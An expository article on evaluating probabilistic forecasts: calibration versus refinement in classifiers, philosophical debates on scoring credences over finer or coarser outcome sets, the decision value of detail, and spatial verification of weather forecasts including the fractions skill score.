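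One study took 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. The network ConvNeXt Tiny had a top-label miscalibration of 0.017 and a grouping loss of at least 0.036. Recalibration reduced its miscalibration to 0.000, but the lower bound on its grouping loss was still 0.039. A vision transformer, ViT B-16, had similar accuracy and more miscalibration, 0.044, but the lower bound on its grouping loss was only 0.019. Ranking the two networks by calibration alone would favour ConvNeXt Tiny, although recalibration easily corrects the transformer's greater miscalibration.

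Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. The result was similar for a language model that assigned topics to questions, with a lower bound of 0.015 on topics not seen in fine-tuning and 0.000 on familiar ones. A lower bound of zero doesn't rule out grouping loss, since the tree may have missed the relevant differences.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

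A trained model is easy to recalibrate but its refinement is hard to improve, so it makes sense to train for refinement first. Developers usually stop training a network when its loss on held-out validation data is lowest. Berta and colleagues found that miscalibration and refinement loss reach their minimums at different times during training, so this rule is a compromise that minimises neither. A network often keeps getting better at separating the classes after it has started to become overconfident.

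Their alternative relies on the refinement loss being the loss after the best relabelling. After each pass through the training data, they apply temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities in a forecast to the same power β and rescales them to add up to 1. They choose the β that gives the lowest validation loss and record that loss. They then keep the version of the network with the lowest recorded loss and calibrate it by the same method. They fit only β each time, so there is little risk of overfitting.

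They trained two networks ten times on each of three image collections and applied temperature scaling to the final network in every case. The table gives average log scores on test images, in nats.

| Network and images | Stopped at lowest loss | Stopped at lowest loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
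| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvement on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is about 3%, with almost no change in accuracy. There is hardly any improvement on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Berta and colleagues also tested the method on 196 tabular datasets, and it helped on most of those with at least 10,000 cases. Results on smaller ones were noisy.

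Temperature scaling corrects only a general tendency to be too confident or too cautious. Berta and colleagues prove that it removes all miscalibration for a linear model of two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs. In other cases some miscalibration may remain, and the method counts it as refinement loss.

An evaluator could also use recalibration to compare the refinement of two models with different outcome spaces, but the result can depend on whether the evaluator merges outcomes before or after recalibrating. Suppose a model gives dry 0.5, rain 0.3 and snow 0.2, and the fitted power is β = 2. Recalibrating first gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the probability of wet falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Merging rain and snow into wet first gives dry and wet 0.5 each, and recalibration leaves both unchanged for any β. To compare the models on dry/wet, the evaluator should merge the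 outcomes first, recalibrate both models on the same held-out days, and score them on new ones.

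## Whether a more detailed model is better in itself

Merging outcomes or extending the coarser forecast lets us compare two models on the same outcomes, but neither method settles whether the finer model deserves credit simply for predicting more. Philosophers have asked the same question about people's credences, or degrees of belief. A credence function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each proposition a person has considered. Philosophers ask whether we can rank two people by accuracy if they have credences in different sets of propositions, and whether having credences in more propositions counts in a person's favour.

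These questions belong to epistemic utility theory, which applies decision theory to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that the theory replaces actions with possible states of belief, and practical payoffs with purely epistemic value. Many philosophers take that value to be accuracy and measure it with a proper score.

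The theory's best-known argument supports probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. In an example adapted from Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy*, someone gives snow a credence of 0.7 and wet weather 0.4. This is incoherent, because the weather is wet whenever it snows. If she gave both 0.55, her total squared error would be smaller whatever happened: 0.405 instead of 0.45 if it snows, 0.505 instead of 0.85 if it rains, and 0.605 instead of 0.65 if it stays dry. The second pair of credences is said to dominate the first. With a strictly proper score, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones dominate them, and nothing dominates coherent credences. But this argument only compares credences in the same propositions.

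### Gaining and losing concepts

In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr argues that some comparisons between different sets of propositions must be possible. She notes that people lack opinions about things they can't conceive of. Someone who has never seen red can't consider the different ways seeing it might be, and someone who has always lived in the tropics may never have thought of snow. Such gaps needn't be irrational. But Carr thinks it is irrational to change a credence without new evidence, and this includes dropping the proposition altogether.

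She distinguishes four claims:

- Losing a distinction is always irrational.
- Losing a distinction is sometimes irrational.
- Gaining a distinction is always permissible.
- Gaining a distinction is sometimes permissible.

Carr finds all four plausible for an ideal reasoner, who doesn't have to worry about mental clutter, but she commits only to the two weaker ones. Either is enough for her argument, because if it is ever irrational for someone to stop distinguishing rain from snow, we must be able to compare the value of that person's credences before and after.

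Carr defends having even concepts that may seem worth losing, such as insulting labels that presuppose something false. In Carr's view, the mistake is to apply such a concept, not to have it. Someone who lost the concept could no longer know exactly what people who use the label believe, or explain to them what is wrong with it.

Her other argument concerns two people who have the same credences, except that one also has perfectly accurate credences in some further propositions. That person must be at least as accurate overall, so the two are comparable.

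A cautious theorist might assign a range of values to a person whose credences have gaps, with one value for each way of filling the gaps. Carr objects that this range would include the value of every extension of the person's credences. Those credences would then never rank above or below any of their extensions, so losing a distinction could never count as a mistake under the theory.

### Four ways of adding up accuracy

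If comparisons are possible, the next problem is how to combine the accuracy of single credences into an overall score. Carr considers someone who has a credence of 0.8 in a true proposition, A, and could also adopt a credence of 0.6 in another proposition, B. The table applies four rules to this case, using squared errors and counting each proposition once. Lower scores are better under all four rules.

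| Rule | A only | A and B, B true | A and B, B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the errors | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average the errors | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Subtract 1 from each error, then add | −0.96 | −1.80 | −1.60 |
| Add the errors, treating a missing credence as 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The first rule in effect scores having no opinion as perfect accuracy. Any new credence that is not perfect therefore makes the score worse, so the best policy is to have opinions only about logical truths and falsehoods.

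Averaging the errors also favors dropping every uncertain proposition. The person with credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B expects squared errors of 0.16 and 0.24, an average of 0.20. If she dropped B, she would expect an average of 0.16. If she also dropped A and kept only propositions she is certain of, she would expect an average of zero.

The third rule rewards closeness to the truth instead of penalising distance from it. Any new credence then counts as a gain unless it is as wrong as possible. Carr regards this as a reasonable position, but it gives having no opinion the same score as being certain of a falsehood. It also rewards people for forming opinions irrationally, for example by becoming certain of both a proposition and its negation.

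Under the fourth rule, a new credence improves the score if it does better than chance and worsens it if it does worse. Carr finds this attractive, but a fixed value of 0.5 doesn't work when there are many exclusive possibilities, since someone who has never considered ten kinds of weather can't coherently give each of them 0.5. She therefore suggests scoring the most noncommittal coherent extension of the person's credences. This is the even split again, and she acknowledges that it depends on how the theorist lists the possibilities.

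### Phoebe and Daphne

If credences that do better than chance have positive value, many barely accurate credences can outweigh a few very accurate ones. Pettigrew (2018), in *The Population Ethics of Belief*, describes two people, Phoebe and Daphne. Phoebe has very accurate credences in 1 million propositions. Daphne has credences in the same propositions and 999 million others, but each of her credences is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate.

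Pettigrew compares this to a problem in population ethics. If a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, then for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Two familiar alternatives are to average wellbeing, or to sum how far each member's wellbeing is above or below some critical level.

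To apply these three views to credences, suppose Phoebe assigns a credence of 0.99 to each true proposition and Daphne assigns 0.51. Let the value of a credence be 0.25 minus its squared error, so a credence of 0.5 has a value of zero. We set the critical level at 0.24, the value of a 0.9 credence in a true proposition. Higher numbers in this table are better.

| View | Phoebe | Daphne |
|---|---|---|
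| Total | 249,900 | 9,900,000 |
| Average | 0.2499 | 0.0099 |
| Total above the critical level | 9,900 | −230,100,000 |

On the total view, Daphne's credences are about 40 times as valuable as Phoebe's. Phoebe's are more valuable on the other two views, but those views have implausible consequences in other cases.

Talbot tests the average view with a person who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions. That person's average accuracy is perfect, so on this view she does as well as someone who knows everything, and better than someone who is 99.9% confident of every truth.

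On the critical-level view, good credences are harmful if they fall below the threshold. Talbot compares adding one certain belief in a falsehood with adding many credences of 0.89 in truths. With the values above, the false belief lowers the total by 0.99 and each credence of 0.89 lowers it by 0.0021. Adding 472 of these credences is therefore worse than becoming certain of something false.

Another option is to let each credence count for less as the number of credences grows. For example, we could multiply the total value of n credences by 100/(100 + n). Phoebe then has 25 and Daphne 1. But suppose someone has 100 perfect credences, with a total of 12.5 under this rule. Adding 100 more, each worth 0.01, lowers her total to 8.7, while becoming certain of one falsehood instead lowers it only to 12.1. Talbot, drawing on results by Gustaf Arrhenius in population ethics, rejects diminishing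 value because it has consequences like this.

Being unsure which view is right may not help much either. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider people who are unsure about population ethics and maximise expected moral value. As the number of lives grows, this approach increasingly favours the option that is better on the total and critical-level views, even for people who think those views are unlikely. Something similar could happen with credences, because a total, unlike an average, grows with the number of propositions.

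According to Talbot, Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion about credences, on the grounds that every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences.

### Interesting and boring propositions

Talbot thinks accepting the conclusion would undermine the whole theory. He compares a person who confidently and correctly believes all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a person who has a vast number of barely accurate credences about whether arbitrary points in space contain a particle. The second person may have more of something, but Talbot thinks she plainly isn't better off. A measure that ranks her higher isn't measuring anything worth having, so it can't explain why people ought to be rational.

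His solution is to distinguish interesting propositions from boring ones, and to give credences in boring ones either no value or infinitesimal value. If these credences had any ordinary positive value, enough of them would outweigh all human wisdom. This option isn't available in population ethics, where it would mean that some people's wellbeing hardly counts.

The distinction between interesting and boring propositions weakens the argument for probabilism. Suppose the exact probability of snow is interesting and the probability of wet weather is boring. If it snows, the incoherent person who gave snow 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 on the interesting question, while the coherent person who gave it 0.55 has an error of 0.20, so the coherent credences no longer dominate. Talbot proves that for some pairs of propositions, no coherent credences dominate any incoherent ones. He also rejects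 the reply that coherence has better expected value, because calculating that value would require credences about which propositions are interesting, and many of those credences would themselves be boring.

Small weights don't cause this problem if they are positive real numbers and are the same in every situation. If wet weather always counted for 1% as much as snow, a person who gave both 0.697 would do better than the incoherent person whatever happened. The argument fails because Talbot's weights are zero or infinitesimal, or vary with the state of the world. An evaluator can therefore give less weight to unimportant outcomes and still have a strictly proper score, but enough unimportant outcomes will again dominate the total.

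Pérez Carballo (2022) suggests in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory* that defenders of the theory could deny that wisdom is relevant to epistemic evaluation. He also suspects that a proposition counts as wisdom only for someone with enough other beliefs to see its connections, which makes Talbot's comparison harder to interpret.

### Whether a forecaster should prefer her own probabilities

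Philosophers call credences immodest if the person who holds them expects them to score at least as well as any alternative. Strictly proper scores guarantee this for alternatives that use the same outcomes. Pérez Carballo investigates what happens when they may use other outcomes.

In his framework, each credence function P assigns probabilities to the cells of one finite partition of the possible worlds. A generalised score applies to every credence function on every partition, and it is partition-wise proper if it is proper on each partition separately. The generalised Brier score, for example, is the ordinary Brier score applied to whichever partition a credence function is defined on.

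Now let S(Q, s) be the penalty for a forecast Q when outcome s occurs. If Q has the same outcomes as P or coarser ones, the holder of P can calculate its expected penalty,

Σ_s P(s) S(Q, s),

because each outcome s of P lies inside a single outcome of Q.

If Q is finer than P, or the two partitions cross, P doesn't contain enough information for this calculation. Pérez Carballo then uses Q's best and worst expected penalties across all extensions of P to the coarsest partition that refines both.

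Suppose a dry/wet forecaster gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so she expects a Brier score of 0.5. She considers switching to 0.5 for dry, 0.4 for rain and 0.1 for snow. The new forecast would score 0.42 on a dry day, 0.62 on a rainy day and 1.22 on a snowy day. Its expected score is 0.52 if all wet days are rainy and 0.82 if all are snowy, so she expects to do worse with it even in the best case.

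### Why the Brier score favours knowing less

Pérez Carballo proves, however, that under the generalised Brier score, anyone who is less than certain expects some coarser forecast to score better than their own.

Suppose P gives some outcome s₀ a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Merge outcomes until one cell has probability 1, which is always possible because we can merge them all. The coarsened forecast P* is certain of that cell, so its expected penalty is 0. If s₀ occurs, however, P's penalty is at least

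(1 − P(s₀))² > 0.

Brier penalties are never negative, and s₀ has positive probability, so P's expected penalty is greater than 0. The holder of P therefore expects P* to score better.

In the first season of the main example, the exact forecaster can improve her expected score from 0.625 to 0 by forecasting only that there will be weather.

Dividing the score by the number of cells doesn't help, because zero divided by any number is still zero. In the example, her averaged scores would be 0.208 on three outcomes, 0.25 on two and 0 on one. She would rather report all three outcomes than only dry and wet, but she would still rather report nothing.

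A defender of the theory might reply that only forecasts with the same outcomes count as alternatives. Pettigrew restricts judgments of rationality in this way. Pérez Carballo answers that if a person could have had any other credences in the propositions she understands, she could also have had credences in only some of them. A finer forecast may not be available to her, because she may be unable to conceive of the extra propositions. He concludes that a suitable score should be downwards proper, meaning that no one expects to do better with a coarser forecast.

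### Paying a bonus for each outcome

The Brier score can meet this requirement if the evaluator subtracts a bonus θ from the penalty for each outcome the forecaster lists. Merging two outcomes with probabilities a and b still lowers the expected Brier score by 2ab, but it also removes one bonus, so the expected total changes by θ − 2ab. The forecaster never expects to gain from merging if this change is never negative. Since a + b is at most 1, 2ab is at most 1/2, which it reaches when both probabilities are 1/2, so the bonus must be at least 1/2. With a bonus of 1/2, the exact three-outcome forecast has an expected score of 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the dry/wet forecast has 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The more detailed forecast now has the lower, and therefore better, expected score.

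Pérez Carballo doubts that epistemic value alone could justify such a bonus. With a bonus of 1/2, a credence in a truth is better than no opinion only if it is above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, and he sees no reason why that number should matter. A bonus of 1 would avoid this threshold by making every credence in a truth at least as good as no opinion. But then someone almost certain that burning releases phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, would do better on the true proposition that burning doesn't release it than someone who has never thought about phlogiston.

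The bonus also rewards padding the list of outcomes. A forecaster could divide snow into "snow" and "snow that falls upwards", give the second a probability of 0, and improve her score by 1/2 without predicting anything new. Evaluators who use the bonus would have to control the list themselves.

Pérez Carballo leaves defenders of the theory with two options. They can deny that the value of a set of credences depends only on the values of the separate credences, or they can let the value of a credence depend on what the proposition is about. Talbot does the second by distinguishing interesting from boring propositions.

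### The impossibility of universal immodesty

A bonus stops forecasters from wanting less detail but makes them want more. Pérez Carballo proves that this conflict is unavoidable. He takes six rules from the literature on imprecise probabilities for choosing between options with uncertain expected values, and uses each to define immodesty across all partitions. The most demanding version requires a forecaster to expect her own forecast to score at least as well as any rival in the rival's best case. The least demanding requires this only in the rival's worst case.

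No score satisfies the most demanding version if ties don't count. Suppose every forecaster expects to do strictly better with her own forecast than with a coarser one. Let P be a dry/wet forecast and P* an extension of it to dry, rain and snow. Someone who holds P* expects it to beat P. She and the holder of P expect the same score for P, because they agree about dry and wet. But P* is one of the extensions that the holder of P has to consider, so in the best case P* beats P.

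The least demanding version also fails for every continuous score if ties don't count. The proof uses Grünwald and Dawid's work on worst cases. Every coarse forecast has an extension whose worst-case expected score equals the score expected by someone who holds that extension. If that person expects to beat the coarse forecast, the coarse forecaster expects to lose to the extension even in the worst case.

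The bonus of 1/2 illustrates this. The dry/wet forecaster who gives each outcome 0.5 expects a score of −0.5. If she split her wet probability evenly between rain and snow, she would expect −0.875, whatever the actual proportion of rain to snow on wet days. With the bonus, she would prefer the even split although she knows nothing about snow.

These results require few assumptions. There must be a limit to how good a score can get, and scores must improve when probabilities move closer to the truth. Pérez Carballo doesn't assume that epistemic value is accuracy or a sum over propositions. Allowing ties saves the most demanding version only for scores that aren't strictly proper on each partition.

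A forecaster can be immodest in one direction, expecting their own forecast to score at least as well as any finer one or any coarser one, depending on the scoring rule. Under the log score, a forecaster never has a reason to want finer outcomes, because an extension of a coarse forecast can at best match its score. The spherical score favors finer outcomes. In Pérez Carballo's version, higher scores are better, and an outcome with probability p adds √(p² + (1 − p)²) to the expected score. The exact forecaster in the example expects 2.29 on three outcomes, 1.41 on two and 1 on one.

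| Score | Ever expects to gain from coarser outcomes? | Ever expects to gain from finer outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | no |
| Log | yes | no |
| Brier with a bonus of 1/2 per outcome | no | yes |
| Spherical, summed over outcomes | no | yes |

For scores that are sums over outcomes, the last column depends only on the reward for giving probability 0 to an outcome that doesn't occur. Forecasters can gain by listing more outcomes if this reward is positive, but not if it is zero, as in the ordinary Brier and log scores. An evaluator who chooses between these scores is therefore also deciding how to value detail, even if they choose for other reasons.

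### What detail is worth to a road authority

Ordinary decision theory avoids this difficulty because it takes the relevant outcomes from the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it describes states of the world "in as much detail as required". How much detail that is depends on the payoffs. Let L(a, x) be the cost of action a if outcome x occurs, so the expected cost of a is

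Σ_x p(x) L(a, x).

If the cost is the same for every outcome x in a coarse cell A, we can write it as L(a, A), and the expected cost becomes

Σ_A p(A) L(a, A).

The finer probabilities have dropped out, so they can't affect the decision. If the cost varies within a cell, they may.

Take the season with settled and unsettled days from the discussion of calibration, and apply its probabilities to nights.

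| Kind of night | Share of nights | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 50% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unsettled, mild | 25% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Unsettled, cold | 25% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The detailed model gives these probabilities exactly. The coarse model gives only the chance of wet weather, 20% on settled nights and 80% on unsettled ones.

A market organiser can move the stalls indoors for £3,000. If the stalls stay outside and it rains or snows, the damage costs £10,000 either way. With either model, the organiser moves the stalls only on unsettled nights and the average cost is £2,500 a night, so the detailed model is worth nothing extra to the organiser.

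A road authority can salt its roads for £3,000. If it snows on unsalted roads, accidents and closures cost £10,000, but rain does no harm. The authority should salt whenever the chance of snow exceeds 30%. With no forecast, it knows only that a quarter of nights are snowy, so it never salts and pays £2,500 a night on average.

With the coarse model, the authority also needs to know what share of wet nights are snowy. Its records show that half are, so the chance of snow is 10% on settled nights and 40% on unsettled ones. It salts on unsettled nights, at an average cost of £2,000. With the detailed model, it salts only on cold unsettled nights, and the average cost falls to £1,500. It should therefore be willing to pay up to £500 a night more for the detailed forecast.

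The value of the detail depends on the price of salting.

| Cost of salting | Average cost, coarse model | Average cost, detailed model | Value of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £500 | £500 | £0 |
| £3,000 | £2,000 | £1,500 | £500 |
| £4,000 | £2,500 | £1,750 | £750 |
| £6,000 | £2,500 | £2,250 | £250 |
| £8,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 | £0 |

If salting is very cheap, the authority salts every night, and if salting is very expensive, the authority never salts. In both cases the extra information does not change its decision.

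The Brier score for snow summarises a table like this. If every cost of salting between £0 and £10,000 were equally likely, the detail would be worth £225 a night on average. That equals £10,000 multiplied by half the difference between the two models' one-term Brier scores for snow. The detailed model scores 0.12 and the coarse model, with its wet probability split evenly, scores 0.165, a difference of 0.045.

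Inaccurate detail can do harm. Suppose a third model has as many outcomes as the good one and gives the right chance of wet weather every night, but gets mild and cold nights the wrong way round, forecasting a 70% chance of snow on the mild ones and 10% on the cold ones. An authority that trusted it would salt on the wrong nights and pay £3,000 on average, £500 more than with no forecast.

### Whether the practical answer settles the question

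An evaluator who knows which decisions depend on a forecast needs only the road authority's calculation. The payoffs determine which distinctions matter and how much, so detail needs no further value of its own. But this doesn't answer the philosophical question, which is about the value of accurate beliefs apart from their use. Talbot anticipates the suspicion that his example confuses this value with usefulness, so he replaces the human wisdom in it with elegant but useless theorems in mathematics and logic. He still finds them more valuable than any number of vague opinions about particles.

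The practical approach does support a limited preference for detail that resembles Carr's view. A user can always ignore the difference between rain and snow by adding their probabilities. If a finer model takes the same resources as a coarser one and gives the same probabilities for dry and wet, then by Blackwell's result a user who knows the models' records can do at least as well with the finer one in any decision. This argument doesn't require deciding how many points an extra outcome deserves.

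When each model is better at something, which one is better overall depends on the user. Suppose a new coarse model always predicts correctly whether a night will be dry or wet, but half of its wet nights are still snowy and it doesn't predict which. If salting costs £4,000, the road authority pays £2,000 a night with this model and £1,750 with the detailed one. The market organiser pays £1,500 with the new model and £2,500 with the detailed one. A council with one market and one road depot would choose the new model, because it saves £1,000 on the market and costs only £250 more on the roads. A council with one market and five depots would choose the detailed model.

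## Weather forecasts on grids of different spacing

Weather models divide the atmosphere into cells and give one value of each quantity, such as temperature or rainfall, for each cell. The grid spacing, or distance between neighbouring cells, ranges from about 1 km in some regional models to 100 km or more in some global ones. A model with a finer grid can represent individual thunderstorms and valleys, so its maps usually look more realistic. It may still get a worse score than a coarser model, even when an evaluator scores both on the same cells.

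### The double penalty

In a row of four grid cells, 10 mm of rain falls on the second cell and none on the others. A sharp forecast predicts 10 mm in the first cell and none elsewhere. A second forecast predicts no rain, and a third, blurred forecast predicts 5 mm in each of the first two cells.

| Forecast (mm in each cell) | Squared error, single cells | Squared error, averages of two cells |
|---|---|---|
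| Sharp: 10, 0, 0, 0 | 200 | 0 |
| No rain: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Blurred: 5, 5, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |

The sharp forecast has two errors of 10 mm, one where the storm occurred and one where the model predicted it, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The forecast of no rain has only the first error. If the evaluator averages the rain over the first two cells and over the last two, the sharp forecast has no error, while the forecast of no rain is still wrong.

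The blurred forecast does best on single cells, although it never predicts heavy rain. Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, explain this with a formula. If a forecast has the right average, its mean squared error is

s_f² + s_o² − 2 r s_f s_o,

where s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecast and observed values, and r is the correlation between them. For a given correlation, the error is smallest when s_f = r s_o, so a forecaster who cares only about this score should make the forecast less variable than the weather. With s_o = 1 and r = 0.6, a forecast as variable as the weather has an error of 0.8, and shrinking its variations to 60% lowers the error to 0.64. If r is below 0.5, a realistic forecast does worse than one that gives the average everywhere.

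Misplacing a weather feature by a given distance raises a forecast's mean squared error more when the feature is small. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of amplitude A and gives its mean squared error as A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement as an angle and a full wavelength is 360°. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, so a forecast scores worse with the wave than without it once the wave is displaced by more than a sixth of a wavelength. For a wave 200 km long, a displacement of 50 km gives an error of A², twice the error from leaving the wave out. For a wave of the same amplitude that is 8,000 km long, the same displacement gives an error about 1,300 times smaller than A².

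Which forecast is more useful depends on the user. In another of Goeber and Wilson's examples, rain falls in one of nine boxes. The first forecast puts all the rain in a neighbouring box, while the second spreads the same amount over four boxes, including the right one. A customer who would lose a lot from unexpected light rain should prefer the second forecast, which predicts rain in the right box but also gives three false alarms. A customer who needs to know that heavy rain is possible may prefer the first, because the second predicts only light rain.

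### What happened when forecasters used a finer grid

In *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?* (2001), Mass, Ovens and colleagues compared forecasts for western Washington State at grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km. They interpolated each forecast to the weather stations and scored it there. They published the full study as *Does increasing horizontal resolution produce more skillful forecasts?* (2002).

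| Quantity | From 36 to 12 km | From 12 to 4 km |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and snow | better | generally worse |
| Temperature and wind | much better | slightly better |
| Sea-level pressure | little change | little change |

Rainfall scores were worse partly because of the double penalty and partly because the model really did predict too much rain on windward slopes and mountain crests at 4 km. For heavy rain on windward slopes, however, the 4 km forecasts seemed more accurate than the 12 km ones. Finer grids improved forecasts most downwind of the Olympic Mountains. In one case the 4 km forecast had more realistic structures than the coarser ones, but conventional scores did not show this because of a small timing error.

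A station-by-station score can't distinguish a model that forecasts too much rain from one that forecasts the right amount slightly in the wrong place, so the result doesn't show that detail below 12 km is worthless.

### Upscaling to a common grid

The simplest remedy is upscaling, or averaging the forecast and the observations over larger cells before comparing them. Ebert notes in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* that this method counts a forecast as useful if it has the same average as the observations. That may be the right test for a river catchment, because total rainfall matters more than which hillside it fell on.

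When the cells of two grids don't line up, evaluators often use conservative regridding. The value in a new cell j is

y_j = Σ_i (A_ij / A_j) x_i,

where x_i is the value in old cell i, A_ij is the area that the two cells share, and A_j is the area of the new cell. A new cell that lies half over a cell with 4 mm and half over one with 8 mm therefore gets 6 mm. This method preserves the total rainfall, which interpolation between grid points may not.

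Upscaling is one of the transformations that keep a proper score proper. But a probabilistic forecast of the average requires a joint forecast for the cells, as with the total sales of the two shops. Forecasters usually have one in the form of an ensemble, a set of forecast maps made from slightly different starting conditions or with slight changes to how the model runs. The evaluator can average each map onto the coarser grid and score the resulting set of averages.

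Like any coarsening, upscaling loses the detail inside the larger cells, so the blurred forecast above scores the same as the sharp one. The result also depends on where the cell boundaries fall. If the sharp forecast had put the storm in the third cell instead of the first, it would still have been off by one cell, but the storm would have been in the other pair. The double penalty would then return, with a squared error on the averages of 50, against 25 for a forecast of no rain.

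### Neighbourhoods and the fractions skill score

Neighbourhood methods avoid fixed boundaries by centring a window on every cell in turn. The best-known is the fractions skill score (FSS), from Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*. The evaluator puts the forecast and the radar observations on one grid, chooses a threshold such as 4 mm, and marks every cell that exceeds it. For a square window centred on cell i, let M_i be the fraction of marked cells in the forecast and O_i the fraction in the observations. Then

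FSS = 1 − Σ (M_i − O_i)² / (Σ M_i² + Σ O_i²).

The denominator is the largest squared error the two sets of fractions could produce, which occurs when no window contains both forecast and observed rain. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Roberts and Lean give an example with a window of 5 × 5 cells. The forecast is wrong at the central cell, where radar shows rain and the model predicts none. But the radar and forecast maps both have rain in 6 of the 25 cells, so the forecast is correct for the window as a whole.

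In one dimension we can calculate the whole score. If a storm one cell wide is d cells out of place in a long row, and the window is n cells wide with n at least d, the fractions differ in 2d windows by 1/n each. This gives

FSS = 1 − (2d/n²) / (2n/n²) = 1 − d/n.

The next table shows the score for each of the three forecasts from the first example, with dry cells on either side and a threshold of 4 mm.

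| Window width (cells) | Sharp, one cell out | Blurred over two cells | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.769 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0 |

The sharp forecast now beats the forecast of no rain once the window is wider than one cell, but it overtakes the blurred forecast only at a width of five cells. The blurred forecast covers twice the observed area, so its score never exceeds 0.8 at any width, while the sharp forecast's score approaches 1 as the window widens.

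### The scale at which a forecast counts as useful

Because the FSS usually rises with the width of the window, Roberts and Lean look for the smallest width at which it reaches a target,

0.5 + f/2,

where f is the share of cells in which the event occurred. For rare events the target is close to 0.5. By the formula for the displaced storm, the score reaches 0.5 when n = 2d, so the smallest useful width is about twice the displacement. A forecast that puts storms 20 km out of place becomes useful at about 40 km.

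Roberts and Lean ran the UK Met Office's model at spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km, with four forecasts on each of ten days of showers or thunderstorms, and scored the forecasts from all three on a 5 km grid. For rainfall totals above 1 mm in four hours, the 1 km model reached the target at a width of 14 km, the 12 km model at 17 km and the 4 km model at 36 km. The 4 km model did poorly because it produced too little light rain. For totals above 16 mm, the 12 km model didn't reach the target at any width because it seldom produced that much rain.

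To test location separately from amount, they also marked the wettest 5% of cells in each map. The 1 km model reached the target at 65 km and the 12 km model at 84 km. At widths close to 5 km, all the models had much less skill and differed little, so looking only at single cells would have missed most of the benefit. The 1 km model did worse on some days. On 27 April 2004, every model misplaced the storms, and the 12 km model reached the target at 160 km, compared with about 180 km for the 1 km model.

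Meteorologists still use this target. *Boundary-layer scheme selection outweighs microphysics in WRF simulations of the August 2018 Kerala extreme rainfall event* (2026) compared twelve versions of a regional model on a grid with 0.25° spacing (about 28 km). Rain exceeded 50 mm a day in 35.9% of cells, which put the target at 0.679. Six versions scored above 0.8 on single cells, one needed a window of about 250 km to reach the target, and another didn't reach it with any window tested.

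Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, use a score of 0.5 as a rough lower limit for useful rainfall forecasts from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They scored forecasts of daily rain over Europe in June and December 2019, using windows up to about 200 km wide. In December, forecasts of more than 1 mm were useful at nearly all widths and up to ten days ahead. In June, they stopped being useful after eight or nine days. Forecasts of more than 20 mm still had some skill in December, but only for wide windows and a short time ahead.

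The usual target has a weak foundation, however. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, point out that its derivation uses one forecast in the numerator and a different one in the denominator, and applies only to single cells. They propose comparing the score with that of a random forecast that marks each cell independently with probability f. For a window w cells wide, the random forecast scores

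2f² / (2f² + f(1 − f)/w² + s²),

where s² is the variance of the observed fractions. If f is 0.1, this gives 0.1 for single cells, far below the usual target of 0.55. For windows 21 cells wide whose observed fractions have a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 0.66, which is above the target. The usual target can thus be too strict for narrow windows and too lenient for wide ones.

Both errors appeared in forecasts of six-hour rainfall over East Africa. The forecast for the evening of 15 March 2019 passed the usual target at a width of about 2,000 km, where the forecast and observed fractions had a strongly negative correlation. It beat the random forecast only at widths below about 200 km. The forecast for 1 March beat the random one at every width but didn't pass the usual target until the width reached about 100 km. Antonio and Aitchison still consider the usual target suitable for estimating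 how far out of place the forecast rain is.

### Whether forecasters can game these scores

The blurred forecast above got a better FSS than the sharp one in a three-cell window because it covered too many cells. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. Suppose the forecast and observed fractions are uncorrelated, and both have a standard deviation equal to the observed frequency of rain. A forecast that predicts rain with the right frequency then has an FSS of 0.5, while one that predicts rain 73% too often has an FSS of 0.58.

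Antonio recommends marking the same percentage of cells in both maps, which removes this advantage. Doing so also hides a real error in the amount of rain, so the evaluator should report that error separately.

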